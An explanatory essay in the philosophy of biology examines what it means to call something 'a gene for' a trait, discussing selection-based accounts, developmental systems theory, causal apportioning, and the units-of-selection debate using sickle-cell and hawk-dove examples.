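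Medical geneticists speak of genes for diseases, but natural selection has not kept those genes because they make people ill. On the modern history account, then, a mutant copy of *BRCA1* is not for cancer. The purple allele in Morgan's flies, *pr*, has survived in laboratories for a century because geneticists want flies with purple eyes. Griffiths imagines pigeon breeders who favour long tails in the false belief that they make the birds fly faster, and concludes that the tail has the biological function of fooling people into thinking it useful. By that reasoning, *pr* may well be for purple eyes, but only because people have bred the flies, and Morgan would not have expected the phrase "a gene for purple eyes" to depend on that.

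Kaplan and Pigliucci reply that researchers should stop talking about genes for diseases and say "associated with" instead. The philosopher Nicholas Agar suggested a similar link between "for" and selection in 1996, but he would let some researchers use the phrase for harmful and neutral effects too. Kaplan and Pigliucci reject this wider use as misleading. They list newspaper reports from 1997 and 1998 of genes for intelligence, a high sex drive and being an "evening person", and believe such reports distort public policy. They say that scientists who talk to journalists can't make words mean whatever they choose, as Humpty Dumpty does in *Through the Looking-Glass*.

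That is a reason to change how geneticists speak, but it doesn't show that they have been talking about functions all along. Sturtevant said in 1915 that he meant something else. "For" doesn't always imply a purpose in ordinary English either, since a recipe for disaster isn't intended to cause one.

A new mutation raises a different problem. Suppose the first person born with FY-0 was already somewhat resistant to malaria. On this view, that person's allele was not for anything, because it came from a copying error and not from selection for its effect. Yet many generations later, an identical allele with the same effect would be for malaria resistance. Some philosophers find this hard to accept and think a useful new trait has a function from the start.

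Kaplan and Pigliucci welcome the result, because they want an account on which genes gain and lose functions as they evolve. They can still say that the mutation made its first carrier resistant. They deny only that resistance explained why she had the allele, and they are right to deny it.

The shortage of evidence is a more serious problem. Kaplan and Pigliucci test their account on *phyB*, a well-studied gene in the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana*. It codes for a molecule that responds to the ratio of red light to far-red light, which is just beyond the red people can see. In direct sun the ratio is about one to one. Nearby plants absorb red light and reflect far-red, so a lower ratio is a sign that a plant will soon have competitors. The plant then branches less, puts its resources into a taller stem, and flowers sooner.

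There is good evidence that this response to shade is an adaptation, and the gene's family is at least a billion years old. Yet it is unclear what *phyB* is for. Mutants differ from normal plants in when their seeds germinate, how many leaves they grow, how they branch and when they flower, but some of these differences may arise only because the mutants grow more slowly. One could say that the gene is for detecting light, for setting off a chain of signals that ends in a plant hormone, or for avoiding shade. Kaplan and Pigliucci find no obvious way to choose which of these steps is the gene's function. Selection can't favour detecting light unless the plant uses the information, but avoiding shade also depends on many other genes.

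They accept that genes known to be for particular traits will be rare, and that there may never be a secure example for any reasonably complex human trait. They see this as an advantage, because anyone who wants to use the phrase will have to study development, ecology and evolutionary history first. But if the case of *phyB* is still unsettled after all this work, biologists need both more data and a rule for choosing among the effects on a single causal chain. The four requirements do not provide that rule.

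### Functions and side-effects

Haig uses two terms where Kaplan and Pigliucci try to use one. A gene's *functions* are the parts of its phenotype that have helped, however indirectly, to pass the gene on from earlier generations. The other parts, whether neutral or harmful, are its *side-effects*. He judges an effect by its average contribution over many occasions, so one lucky escape from a predator does not give a gene a function.

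He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If someone shakes a sieve full of balls, and all the small ones happen to be green, the balls that fall through will be small and green. There has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because their size let them through and their colour made no difference.

The sickle-cell allele is a genetic example of this distinction. It differs from the normal haemoglobin allele by a single letter of DNA, and it makes the blood worse at exchanging oxygen and carbon dioxide. In some circumstances it also changes the shape of red blood cells so that the malaria parasite can't reproduce in them. Where malaria is common, malaria resistance is a function of the allele, and anaemia is a side-effect that persists because the benefit outweighs it. Kaplan and Pigliucci similarly describe a gene for gas exchange that has partly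 evolved into a gene for malaria resistance, and they refuse to call it a gene for anaemia.

Haig counts an effect as a function only if variants of the gene have been eliminated in the past because they lacked the effect, and such variants are still eliminated when they arise. A variant can be eliminated in this sense without disappearing from the population. The normal haemoglobin allele gives no resistance to malaria, but it remains common in malarial regions because two copies of the sickle-cell allele cause disease. The condition requires that malaria has removed many individual copies of the normal allele by killing people who carried them.

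On this view, saying that FY-0 is for malaria resistance means that, where malaria was common, people with FY-0 left more descendants than people with an allele that produces FY, because they were more resistant. Kaplan and Pigliucci don't list an alternative allele among their four requirements, but the third and fourth depend on one, because selection requires variation. So while selection was acting, a gene for a trait in their sense was also a gene for that trait in Sturtevant's sense, since it made a difference to the trait relative to a competing allele.

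Schwartz argues that the modern history account puts this competition in the wrong period. For many useful traits, there may have been no recent variation for selection to act on. Even when harmful variants appear, they may disappear for a reason unrelated to the trait. Biologists who believed that the mouse gene *Syk* was crucial to B cells, a type of immune cell, tested this by breeding mice without it. Most of the mice died before birth or just after it, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. If natural selection removes broken copies of *Syk* at that stage, the gene may stay in the population because of its role in blood vessels rather than in immunity.

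Godfrey-Smith admitted that many claims about functions would be false if the right kind of selection had not acted recently. Griffiths partly protects his own version by also counting selection that *would* have acted if mutations had been as frequent as expected. This covers cases where variants were scarce by chance, but not *Syk*, where variants arise and die for another reason.

Schwartz instead proposes that natural selection must have favoured the trait for an effect at some time, perhaps in the distant past, and that the effect must have recently helped organisms survive and reproduce. *Syk* could then have a function in immunity without recent selection for it. It would still have to contribute to immunity, and mice or their ancestors with one version of the gene must once have done better than those with another because of their B cells, though the losing version may have vanished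 long before mice existed.

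## The view that development gives genes no special claim to a trait

Dawkins asks whether an allele makes a difference to a trait, and Kaplan and Pigliucci ask whether selection has kept a gene because of the trait. We can ask both questions about things other than genes. In many turtle species, nest temperature makes the difference between a male and a female, while in others the sex chromosomes do. Orgogozo and colleagues point out that the two causes have the same effect on the animal. If we can say that a chromosome is for being female, it is hard to see why we can't say the same of a warm nest.

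Developmental systems theorists think that cases like this are everywhere. They hold that every trait depends on many resources, that organisms inherit many of these outside their DNA, and that nothing about how the resources work sets genes apart from the others. Susan Oyama made much of the case in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), and Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray developed it in 1994. According to the encyclopedia article *Developmental Systems Theory* (2015), the theory's name comes from a book in which Donald Ford and Richard Lerner set out a research programme for developmental psychology.

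### What organisms inherit besides DNA

In *The Developmental Systems Alternative*, a chapter of *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) mention parasitic finches that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A female chooses the species that reared her, which she learned to recognise when she was a chick. If one female lays in the wrong kind of nest and her chicks survive, her daughters will look for the new host, and so will their daughters. Two family lines can then differ in their hosts for generations without a difference in DNA causing it.

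This is a problem for Dawkins's claim that genes deserve special treatment in evolution because only they copy themselves "blemishes and all". The finch's mistake is a blemish that her descendants repeat.

Another of the chapter's examples has held up less well. Sterelny and Griffiths describe fire ants, whose queens and colonies take different forms in genetically similar lineages. They say that chemical signals in the nest pass on the form, and that a queen raised from an egg moved to another nest founds a colony like the one she grew up in. But geneticists have since found that colonies with one queen differ from colonies with several in a large block of linked genes, and Orgogozo and colleagues list the social organisation of an ant colony among the effects of a genetic difference. The nest may still matter, but the example is no longer good evidence of inheritance without genes.

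### The argument for causal parity

Nearly every biologist agrees that traits need both genes and an environment, but Oyama thinks this agreement doesn't correct the real mistake. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* (Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez, 2021) quotes a passage in which she says that genetic determinism keeps returning whenever she thinks she can stop arguing against it. The mistake, she says, is to believe that "some influences are more equal than others". People can accept that genes and environment interact and still treat the genes as the plan and everything else as building material.

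Her alternative is *causal parity*, the thesis that genes have no special causal standing among the many factors in development. Parity allows these factors to play different roles. Griffiths and Gray accept that DNA, cell membranes and a child's exposure to language do very different things, but they deny that these differences divide the factors into two basic kinds, genes and everything else.

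The usual defence of genes' special status is that they alone carry information about the finished organism. Sterelny and Griffiths reply that this depends on what "information" means. In one sense, one thing carries information about another if someone can infer the state of the second from the first. If all children get a normal education, a teacher can tell which of them has Dawkins's dyslexia allele by seeing who fails to learn to read. But if all the children have the same alleles and only the teaching varies, their reading carries information about the teaching. Biologists use this principle when they grow genetically identical plants across a landscape to measure differences between sites.

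People often have a richer sense in mind, in which genes hold instructions that a cell can misread. When thalidomide stunts a human embryo's limbs, people say that the drug disrupted the genome's instructions, rather than that the genome contains an instruction to grow stunted limbs on exposure to the drug. This requires some standard for what genes are supposed to do. Natural selection could supply one, since a gene might carry information about the outcomes it was selected to produce. But selection has also shaped other ways that parents influence their young, presumably including the finches' habit of learning their hosts. So appealing to selected functions instead of difference-making still doesn't give genes a special claim to a trait.

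Griffiths accepts the developmental systems argument, but Sterelny would keep a privileged class of copying mechanisms, which exist because they make offspring resemble their parents. He includes many mechanisms besides genes in this class.

### Whether the phrase is incoherent or only misleading

Stegmann (2012), in *Varieties of Parity*, calls developmental systems theory a fairly loose and varied set of views. One can draw two conclusions from it about the phrase "a gene for". The stronger is that the phrase makes no sense, because no gene has an effect of its own for the phrase to refer to. The weaker is that claims about genes for traits are often true but misleading, because people rarely make the equally true claims about other causes.

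Philip Kitcher, who had written the formal definition with Sterelny, attributes the strong conclusion to his opponents and rejects it. He has good reason to, because the parity argument works only if "a gene for a trait" makes sense. Sterelny and Griffiths imagine an allele that gives an animal bold stripes, compared with a rival allele in ordinary conditions. They then say that the same kind of comparison gives us incubation temperatures and cellular chemicals *for* traits. This is a good argument against reserving "for" for genes, but it can't also show that "a gene for bold stripes" is meaningless, because the claim about temperature has the same form.

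Kitcher proposes a principle he calls causal democracy. If an effect depends on several factors, a scientist may study how it depends on any one of them while the others vary. A geneticist can study alleles across a range of temperatures, and an ecologist can study temperature across a range of alleles, without either claiming that the chosen factor is the essential one. Kenneth Schaffner, who examined research on the behaviour of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, also grants that genes are causally on a par with other molecules, though he thinks they have a certain priority as research tools. Waters and the philosopher Marcel Weber go further and look for causal differences between genes and most other factors, such as whether a factor actually varies and how finely it controls the outcome.

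Kitcher blames the survival of determinism on biologists who misapply correct ideas, and complains that Oyama and her allies offer nothing a young researcher could use. Griffiths answers that developmental psychobiologists have long used their approach. He also surveyed biologists and found that those who endorsed describing genes as information seemed less interested in how a gene's surroundings affect its activity. This is some evidence that how biologists talk about genes is related to how they study them. But the correlation doesn't show that the way of talking came first, and the survey asked about "information", a more loaded word than "for".

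### From a changed trait to a made trait

The weaker conclusion needs an explanation of how a true statement leads people to a false belief. Orgogozo and colleagues offer one through an absurd example, asking whether biologists should call a gene a "life gene" if a mutation in it is lethal.

Suppose that an embryo with a broken copy of some gene dies and an embryo with the normal copy lives. On Sturtevant's reading, the normal allele is then for survival rather than death, compared with the broken one, in an otherwise normal embryo. The same is true of a great many other genes. To a newspaper reader, however, "life gene" would suggest a gene that makes organisms alive. The experiment does not support this, because everything else needed to keep the embryo alive was present in both cases, so the comparison did not measure its contribution. Nobody would believe in a life gene, but Orgogozo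 and colleagues think that headlines about genes for longevity or well-being involve the same mistake.

The historian Evelyn Fox Keller, whose work Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez discuss, argues that even specialists in genetics find it hard to separate talk about traits from talk about differences between traits. For example, "Your hair is brown" can describe the pigment in someone's hair or mean that the hair is brown rather than blond.

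Nicholson's *The Organism as a System* (2026) bases a recent version of the criticism on the work of the biologist Paul Weiss (1898–1989). Weiss thought the parts of an organism depend on one another for their existence, so no part could control the rest. Nicholson applies this to "genes for blue eyes". People have blue eyes when they lack the genetic resources to make enough of the brown pigment melanin, so no stretch of DNA produces the blueness. Genetics can explain why someone has blue eyes rather than brown ones, but not why they have eyes at all.

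His other example is *BRCA1*, known as the "gene for breast cancer", though its protein helps prevent cancer. People named the locus after what its mutant allele does, as geneticists did with *white*.

Nicholson accepts everything Sturtevant claimed and objects to what people add to it. But he overstates his case when he says that "necessary participation" is the most anyone can establish between a gene and an outcome. Removing a gene may show only that, but biologists can also add genes or switch them on in new places. When they did this with *eyeless*, flies grew extra eyes, which shows much more than that eyes fail to develop without the gene.

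### Two things called a gene

The confusion also arises because "gene" has two meanings. *The Evolutionary Gene and the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis* (Lu and Bourrat, 2017) describes how the philosopher Lenny Moss separated them. A *gene-P* is whatever biologists identify by its effect on a phenotype, as Morgan's group identified *pr*. The P also stands for prediction, and for preformation, the old doctrine that the adult's form exists in advance in the egg or sperm. A *gene-D* (D for development) is a stretch of DNA that the cell uses as a template to make a molecule.

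A gene-P is often also a gene-D, but either can occur without the other. The stretch of DNA that regulates the *lactase* gene doesn't code for a product, so it is a gene-P and not a gene-D. For the opposite case, Orgogozo and colleagues mention the genes for histones, the proteins that cells wind their DNA around. Some parts of these genes are so important that the only variation left in them is lethal mutations. Histone genes are clearly genes in the developmental sense, but a breeder comparing living, healthy organisms would never discover them.

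Even the developmental sense of "gene" has proved ambiguous under closer study, because cells often cut and rejoin the copies they make of a gene and can get several products from one stretch of DNA. Griffiths and Karola Stotz therefore distinguish a *nominal* molecular gene, a sequence that biologists have labelled by its function, from a *postgenomic* one, the collection of DNA pieces that actually serves as the template for a product.

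People often slide towards a "life gene" by switching from gene-P to gene-D. A researcher finds a gene-P by comparing organisms, traces it to a stretch of DNA, learns which protein it codes for, and then speaks as if the protein carried out the trait. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent made the reverse complaint in 1977, accusing Dawkins of making a well-established concept fuzzy. Stent expected a gene to be a functional piece of DNA, while Dawkins meant any portion of the genome that lasts long enough for selection to act on it. Lu and Bourrat conclude that the two men were largely talking past each other.

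### Contribution and difference

Developmental systems theorists also object to dividing up the credit for a trait, for instance by calling intelligence 70 per cent genetic. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) helps to show when this objection holds. Dividing the credit makes sense when a particle accelerates because of gravity and electricity, since a physicist can work out each force from its own law and say which contributed more. Sober distinguishes the contribution that a cause makes from the difference that it makes. When causes interact, we may know exactly what difference each one makes although there is no definite answer about how much each contributed.

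For example, an imaginary plant could have either an ordinary allele or a new one, and could grow with or without fertiliser.

| | Ordinary allele, no fertiliser | New allele, no fertiliser | Ordinary allele, fertiliser | New allele, fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The causes add** | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | 40 cm |
| **The causes multiply** | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | 60 cm |

In the first row, the new allele adds 10 cm with or without fertiliser, and fertiliser adds 20 cm with either allele. The tallest plant is 30 cm taller than the shortest, and it is fair to credit 10 cm of that difference to the allele and 20 cm to the fertiliser. But the shortest plant's 10 cm also required genes and soil, and the experiment gives no way to divide that height between them.

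In the second row, the allele doubles the plant's height and fertiliser triples it, so the tallest plant is 50 cm taller than the shortest. If we count the allele first, it adds 10 cm and the fertiliser adds the other 40. If we count the fertiliser first, it adds 20 cm and the allele adds 30. The allele's share therefore depends on the order in which we count them. Removing the allele alone would make the tallest plant 30 cm shorter, and removing the fertiliser alone would make it 40 cm shorter. Together these come to 70 cm, which is more than the plant's entire height of 60 cm.

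Logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, would give the allele about 39 per cent of the credit for the sixfold ratio, but that share doesn't correspond to any particular number of centimetres. Weiss made the same point about a gas, whose volume is proportional to its temperature divided by its pressure. He thought splitting a trait between genes and environment was as unscientific as crediting some of the gas's cubic centimetres to temperature and the rest to pressure. Lewontin had argued in 1974 that nobody can assign such quantities to the causes of a single event when the causes interact.

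In the beetle *Calathus melanocephalus*, the interaction is more extreme. Orgogozo and colleagues report that it grows long wings only if it has two copies of a recessive allele and eats well. If a beetle has one copy and is starving, neither food nor a second copy alone would lengthen its wings, but a second copy does lengthen the wings of a well-fed beetle. If we compare a starved beetle that has one copy with a long-winged one, it is pointless to ask how much of the difference in their wings is genetic.

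So the critics are right that genes often have no definite share in producing a trait. That doesn't count against "a gene for a trait" as Sturtevant and Dawkins used it, because they never claimed that genes had such a share. In the second row of the table, the new allele is for 30 cm of extra height in a fertilised field and for 10 cm in an unfertilised one, and both figures are exact. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez think much of the debate rests on a failure to see this, because both sides notice that many causes interact and wrongly infer that nobody can compare or distinguish the causes.

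### Keeping the conditions in the claim

This defence requires every claim to state its conditions, and Orgogozo and colleagues accept that requirement. In beach mice, a mutation in the gene *Mc1R* lightens the coat only if the mouse also carries a light version of another gene, *Agouti*. Orgogozo and colleagues treat this as one genetic difference with two possible results, a lighter coat or no change, and the *Agouti* locus determines which occurs. The same approach works for the environment. A broken allele of the gene *brx* makes *Arabidopsis* plants grow faster in acidic soil but severely stunts their roots in normal soil. Compared with the working allele, it is an allele for faster growth in acidic soil and for stunted roots in normal soil. When one variant changes several traits (pleiotropy), they count all the changes as its effect. One variant of the gene *EDAR*, for example, affects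 the thickness of hair and the density of sweat glands and mammary glands.

The list of results becomes unmanageable if it covers enough conditions. An allele for a light-sensitive protein affects colour vision only if an eye forms and light reaches it during development, so in a sense every effect depends on other genes and on the environment. Orgogozo and colleagues advise researchers to consider only the environments and alleles that matter for the population they study. This advice is sensible, but it leaves much to the researcher's judgement.

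All of this still allows things other than genes to make a difference. Haig accepts that an accident can cause the difference between two frogs, and he counts genes as different when their faithfully inherited methyl tags differ.

Lu and Bourrat extend this idea, starting from Griffiths and Eva Neumann-Held's definition of an *evolutionary gene* as a heritable unit that causes a difference in phenotype. They argue that mathematical models of evolution define genes purely by their effects, not by what they are made of. They think biologists were too hasty in assuming, when they discovered the structure of DNA, that nothing else could play this role. Lu and Bourrat would include any alternative that organisms pass on and that makes a difference to them, such as a pattern of methyl tags, and they call these alternatives *epialleles*. They concede that evidence for the importance of epialleles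 in evolution may still be weak, but their argument is about whether the theory has room for them.

This keeps the phrase "a gene for" and gives the critics much of what they wanted, since DNA no longer has any special claim to the phrase. But it departs from ordinary usage. On the broadest reading, a finch's memory of the host it learned as a chick would count as an evolutionary gene, and few biologists would call a memory a gene. Many changes in DNA would not count, because they have no effect on the phenotype, although they too become more or less common by chance as a population evolves. The turtle's warm nest would normally remain part of the environment, since a hatchling doesn't pass its temperature on. But if females return to lay on the beach where they hatched, and that beach stays warmer than others, daughters inherit something that makes a difference to the sex of their young.

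## Whether an allele has an effect when that effect depends on other genes

When an allele's effect varies, a geneticist can state the conditions under which it occurs, as Orgogozo and colleagues did for the coats of beach mice. This is harder for an evolutionary biologist, because thousands of copies of one allele exist at once, in bodies that differ at other loci and carry different partner alleles. Dawkins said an allele spreads or dies out because of its effects on bodies. If it helps some bodies and harms others, it is unclear which effect he meant.

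Critics concluded that such an allele has no effect of its own on survival, so natural selection can't act on it as Dawkins described. In their view, selection acts on combinations of alleles or on whole organisms, and allele frequencies change as a by-product. This dispute is part of a long debate about "units of selection". *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) argues that the debate mixes four different questions. Dawkins was mainly asking about *replicators*, which pass on their structure from one generation to the next, while his critics were mainly asking about *interactors*, whose direct interactions with their environment determine which replicators spread. Hardly anyone denies that alleles are replicators, but the claim that they are also interactors is much more controversial.

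### The sickle-cell allele

Biologists can always describe selection by giving each allele a number for how well its copies do. In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), Sober and Lewontin argued that a biologist can calculate this number even when the allele isn't what causes the change. They were replying to George Williams and others, who had argued that evolutionary theory is simplest if all selection is for or against single genes, a view these numbers seem to support. Sober and Lewontin's main example was the sickle-cell allele.

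Let S be the sickle-cell allele and A the normal one. Suppose that in a region with malaria, a newborn's chance of surviving to adulthood is 0.9 with two normal alleles (AA), 1 with one of each (AS), and 0.2 with two sickle-cell alleles (SS). These figures are illustrative. Suppose also that people choose mates without regard to their genotype at this locus, and that S makes up a fraction *q* of newborns' alleles there.

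A copy of S then has another S as its partner with probability *q*, and an A with probability 1 − *q*. Its average chance of survival is (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.2, or 1 − 0.8*q*. For a copy of A, the average is (1 − *q*) × 0.9 + *q* × 1, or 0.9 + 0.1*q*.

| Frequency of S | Average for S copies | Average for A copies | What happens to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.901 | becomes more common |
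| 1/9 (about 0.11) | 0.911 | 0.911 | stays the same |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.93 | becomes rarer |

The frequency of S moves towards 1/9 wherever it starts. When S is rare, 99 out of 100 copies are paired with an A, in people who rarely die of malaria. When its frequency is 0.3, almost a third of the copies are in people with sickle-cell disease, and the frequency falls to about 0.26 in one generation.

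So S is favoured in the first row and disfavoured in the last, although its effect on the blood of an AS or an SS person is the same in both. For Sober and Lewontin, this shows that the averages are artifacts of the arithmetic. Sober's general rule, from *The Nature of Selection* (1984), is that something counts as a cause of survival in a population only if it raises the chance of survival in at least one relevant background and lowers it in none. Swapping an A for an S raises an AA newborn's chance from 0.9 to 1, but it lowers an AS newborn's chance from 1 to 0.2. S therefore fails the test, and Sober concluded that selection here is for the combination AS.

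The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed a related definition in 1981, in which a unit of selection must have heritable differences in fitness that don't depend on context. Lloyd (1986) discusses this definition in *Evaluation of Evidence in Group Selection Debates*.

In the middle row of the table, S and A do equally well on average, yet there is a great deal of selection. Out of 10,000 newborns, about 790 with AA and 99 with SS die before adulthood, while all of those with AS survive. The two averages don't show this selection, which seems to make the critics' case even stronger.

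S has other effects that vary much less than its effect on survival. It leads to the altered form of haemoglobin in both AS and SS people. Even if Sober and Lewontin are right, S can still be an allele for altered haemoglobin, because their argument only casts doubt on the further claim that S has an effect on survival.

The importance of this case also depends on how many alleles behave like S. A theoretical study by Diamantis Sellis and colleagues, described in an H1 Connect evaluation (2012), suggests that temporary advantages for organisms with two different alleles may be very common. Biologists had regarded such advantages as a rare oddity for several decades. The study is a model rather than a count of real cases, so the question is still open.

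### The partner allele as part of the environment

Sterelny and Kitcher answered Sober in the 1988 article where they defined "a gene for". They again treated the partner allele as part of an allele's environment and divided the copies at the locus into two groups according to their partners.

When paired with an A, a copy of S has a survival chance of 1 and a copy of A has 0.9. When paired with an S, a copy of S has 0.2 and a copy of A has 1. S therefore does better than A throughout the first group and worse throughout the second, and which allele does better overall depends on the sizes of the two groups. In the middle row of the earlier table, selection for S in the first group exactly balances selection against it in the second, so the two alleles have the same average survival chance even though people continue to die.

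Sterelny and Kitcher pointed out that biologists already accept this kind of reasoning about animal behaviour. In the hawk–dove model, which Maynard Smith developed with George Price, "hawks" fight over food until they win or get hurt, and "doves" give way to hawks and share with each other. Suppose the food adds 4 points and a serious injury takes away 10. A hawk gets 4 points against a dove and loses an average of 3 against another hawk. A dove gets 2 points against a dove and nothing against a hawk. When one animal in ten is a hawk, hawks average 3.3 points and doves 1.8. When eight in ten are hawks, hawks lose an average of 1.6 and doves gain 0.4. The two do equally well when hawks make up 40 per cent of the population.

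The hawk case has the same structure as the sickle-cell case. Being a hawk helps against some opponents and hurts against others, so it fails Sober's test. Yet biologists say that selection favours hawks when they are rare, and they don't conclude that selection acts on pairs of opponents instead.

Sterelny and Kitcher also objected that Sober's rule would forbid some ordinary claims in evolutionary biology. During the Industrial Revolution, dark peppered moths became common in parts of England where soot had blackened the trees, because birds found it harder to see them there. But real woods are patchy, and a dark moth that lands on a pale trunk is in more danger than a pale moth would be. Under Sober's rule, if a sooty wood had even a few pale trunks, being dark would not be a cause of survival in that wood, and there would be no selection for dark moths, however many escaped the birds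 on the blackened trunks.

Sober could accept this and say that selection favours dark moths on dark trunks and pale moths on pale ones. That is accurate, but Sterelny and Kitcher treat S the same way, and if this is legitimate for trees, it is hard to see why it isn't for partner alleles. He could also say that a few odd trees aren't a relevant background, but then he needs a rule for deciding which backgrounds are relevant, and his argument would depend largely on that rule.

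A partner allele still differs from a tree or an opponent, because the two alleles in a newborn live or die together, whereas a moth can die while the tree stands and a hawk can win while its opponent loses. This gives Sober a reason to treat the two alleles as a unit. But every other allele in the newborn shares the same fate, so the argument supports treating the whole organism as the unit, rather than the combination AS. The two alleles also separate when the organism reproduces. An AS parent passes on only one of them to each offspring, so the combination that does best in each generation has to form again in the next.

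The reply rebuts the claim that S has no effect on survival, because S has two effects and a biologist can say exactly what each is and where it occurs. But the reply doesn't restore the simpler claim that selection favours S, which is true in only one of the groups. It also makes selection on alleles too easy to find. A biologist who can divide a population wherever an effect reverses will always end up with groups in which it doesn't reverse. The uniform effects within those groups are real, but finding them is no evidence that Dawkins's account fits the sickle-cell case better than Sober's does.

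### Whether selection acts on bodies rather than genes

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had a more general objection, which would apply even if every allele had the same effect in every body. In his essay *Caring Groups and Selfish Genes* (1977), he argued that natural selection can't act on genes directly. Predators, diseases and mates interact with bodies, and some bodies survive and reproduce more than others because they are stronger, better insulated or earlier to mature.

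Gould added that bodies don't divide into parts that correspond to single genes, so there is no gene "for" a kneecap or a fingernail. That is true if it means that no gene builds a kneecap alone, a point Sturtevant had already made about pink eyes. But one allele can still make kneecaps larger than another allele would, and selection for larger kneecaps would make that allele more common.

Dawkins agreed that selection usually works through bodies, which he called the genes' "vehicles", but an allele can still be a cause when it acts through a body. If birds eat pale moths because they are pale, and most of these moths are pale because they lack a certain allele, then lacking the allele is part of the reason the birds eat them.

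The philosopher Robert Brandon made Gould's objection more precise in 1982, using *screening off*, an idea from probability theory. One factor screens off another from an outcome when, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't change the probability of the outcome, but not the other way around. Brandon argued that phenotype screens off genotype from reproductive success. Changing an organism's body can affect how many young it has even if its genes stay the same, but changing its genes can't affect that number unless something about its body changes too.

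For example, suppose that in a sooty wood 60 per cent of dark moths and 40 per cent of pale ones survive. Suppose also that one in ten moths with a genotype for dark wings turns out pale because it was in a cold spot as a pupa. If we know that a moth is dark, its chance of survival is 0.6, and learning its genotype doesn't change that. If we know only that it has the genotype, its chance is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58, and learning that it is pale lowers that chance to 0.4. In this sense phenotype screens off genotype, which Brandon takes as a sign that selection acts on phenotypes.

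Sterelny and Kitcher replied that this result depends on letting the environment vary. The pale moths with the dark genotype came from cold spots. If we consider only pupae in warm places, every moth with the genotype is dark. Its chance of survival is then 0.6 given either its genotype or its colour, so neither screens off the other. The same method works for a single allele if we also fix the allele it is paired with.

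Chance events during development produce some differences between real organisms even when their genes and surroundings are the same, so the two probabilities won't always match exactly. When they do match, this removes Brandon's reason for choosing the phenotype but doesn't give a reason for choosing the gene.

But a deeper problem with the test is that it favours the latest cause in a chain. Whether a bird notices a moth screens off the moth's colour from its survival, since an unnoticed pale moth is as safe as an unnoticed dark one. Biologists would still conclude that there was selection for dark wings. Screening off shows which of two causes is closer to the outcome, but evolutionary biologists often want to know about the more distant one.

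In some cases, selection does act on alleles almost directly. *Why the Gene Will Not Return* (Lloyd 2005) describes the *t*-allele of the house mouse, which Lewontin and Leslie Dunn studied around 1960. In a male with one *t*-allele and one normal allele, more than 80 per cent of the sperm carry *t*, instead of the expected half. The *t*-allele gains this advantage over the normal allele inside the male's body, so the advantage doesn't depend on how he fares with predators or mates. Lloyd, who otherwise sides with Dawkins's critics, agrees that genes are interactors in cases like this.

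### Different models of the same causes

In 1990 Kitcher, Sterelny and C. Kenneth Waters argued that biologists could stop debating what the real unit of selection is. A model that assigns fitnesses to alleles and one that assigns them to genotypes can describe the sickle-cell case equally well, so the three philosophers saw no further fact about which model is right.

Waters (2005), in *Why Genic and Multilevel Selection Theories Are Here to Stay*, defended a more careful version, arguing that the two models agree about which causes exist, both at the level of alleles and above it, and differ only in how they divide them up. In the genotype model, selection acts on the pair AS, whose environment includes malaria. In the allele model, selection acts on a single S, whose environment includes both malaria and the A beside it. The number 1 appears in both models for this case, describing how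 well the pair does in the first and how well a single allele does when paired with an A in the second.

Waters supported this with James Woodward's theory of causation, in which a cause is, roughly, something we could manipulate to change its effect. This theory suits single alleles because replacing one A with an S would change a newborn's chance of surviving whether the newborn had AA or AS. The allele is therefore a cause of survival in both children, even though it works in opposite directions.

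Lloyd thinks the allele model isn't a real alternative to the genotype model, because it takes everything of value from it. The survival chances it gives S when paired with A and when paired with S are just the fitnesses of AS and SS under new names. She cites a proof by Godfrey-Smith and Lewontin (1993) that biologists can write such models using either allele frequencies or genotype frequencies. In their derivation, a genotype's fitness still appears in the allele model. *Pluralism without Genic Causes?* (Lloyd, Dunn and colleagues, 2005), a rejoinder to Waters, adds that the researchers who worked out the inheritance of sickle-cell anaemia in 1923 and 1947 used a model with two alleles per person.

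Waters replies that information about genotypes isn't exclusive to the genotype model. He has a point, since the history shows where the information came from, but both models could still be true. Similarly, a field's length in metres can be correct even if someone first measured it in feet and then converted the result.

Lloyd has a stronger argument, which she credits to correspondence with Lewontin. The formulas 1 − 0.8*q* and 0.9 + 0.1*q* hold only if people mate at random with respect to the locus. Suppose S has a frequency of 0.1. Under random mating, 10 per cent of S copies are paired with another S, and S does slightly better than A (0.92 against 0.91). Now suppose many people marry relatives, so that 19 per cent of S copies are paired with another S and only 9 per cent of A copies are paired with an S. The average for S falls to about 0.85 and the average for A hardly changes, so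 S is now at a disadvantage even though its frequency is still 0.1.

So the frequency of an allele isn't enough to predict what will happen to it. A biologist must also know the genotype frequencies, which show how often each allele occurs with each partner allele. Even confirming that mating is random requires counting genotypes. If biologists instead measured the average fitness of S in every generation, they would have a record of its past but couldn't predict what would happen in the next generation.

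This refutes the view that biologists can model selection with allele frequencies alone. It less clearly refutes Sterelny and Kitcher, who counted an allele's partner as part of its environment and never said that biologists could ignore the partner. Lloyd also concedes that a model tracking only genotypes can't predict the next generation either, because organisms don't pass on their genotypes, and the biologist has to work out which alleles go into the eggs and sperm. So if needing information from another level disqualified alleles as causes, it would disqualify genotypes as well.

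Her other main argument, about discovery, again uses the house mouse. Besides getting into most of a male's sperm, the *t*-allele makes males with two copies sterile. Even after allowing for both effects, Lewontin and Dunn found the allele less often than they expected. House mice breed in small groups, and in some groups every male has two *t*-alleles. The females then have no young, and the group dies out along with its *t*-alleles. When Lewontin and Dunn added group extinction to their model, they found it had a substantial effect.

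In 1991 Waters showed how to describe all of this from the standpoint of one allele, by counting the partner allele, the sex of the body it is in, and the make-up of the breeding group as parts of its environment. Lloyd asks how he would know to include the group. Biologists learned that the group mattered by looking for selection between groups, and she says nobody has discovered such an effect by starting from the allele model. She blames Williams's advice to consider higher levels only after gene-level explanations have failed, which many biologists took as a reason never to look at higher levels.

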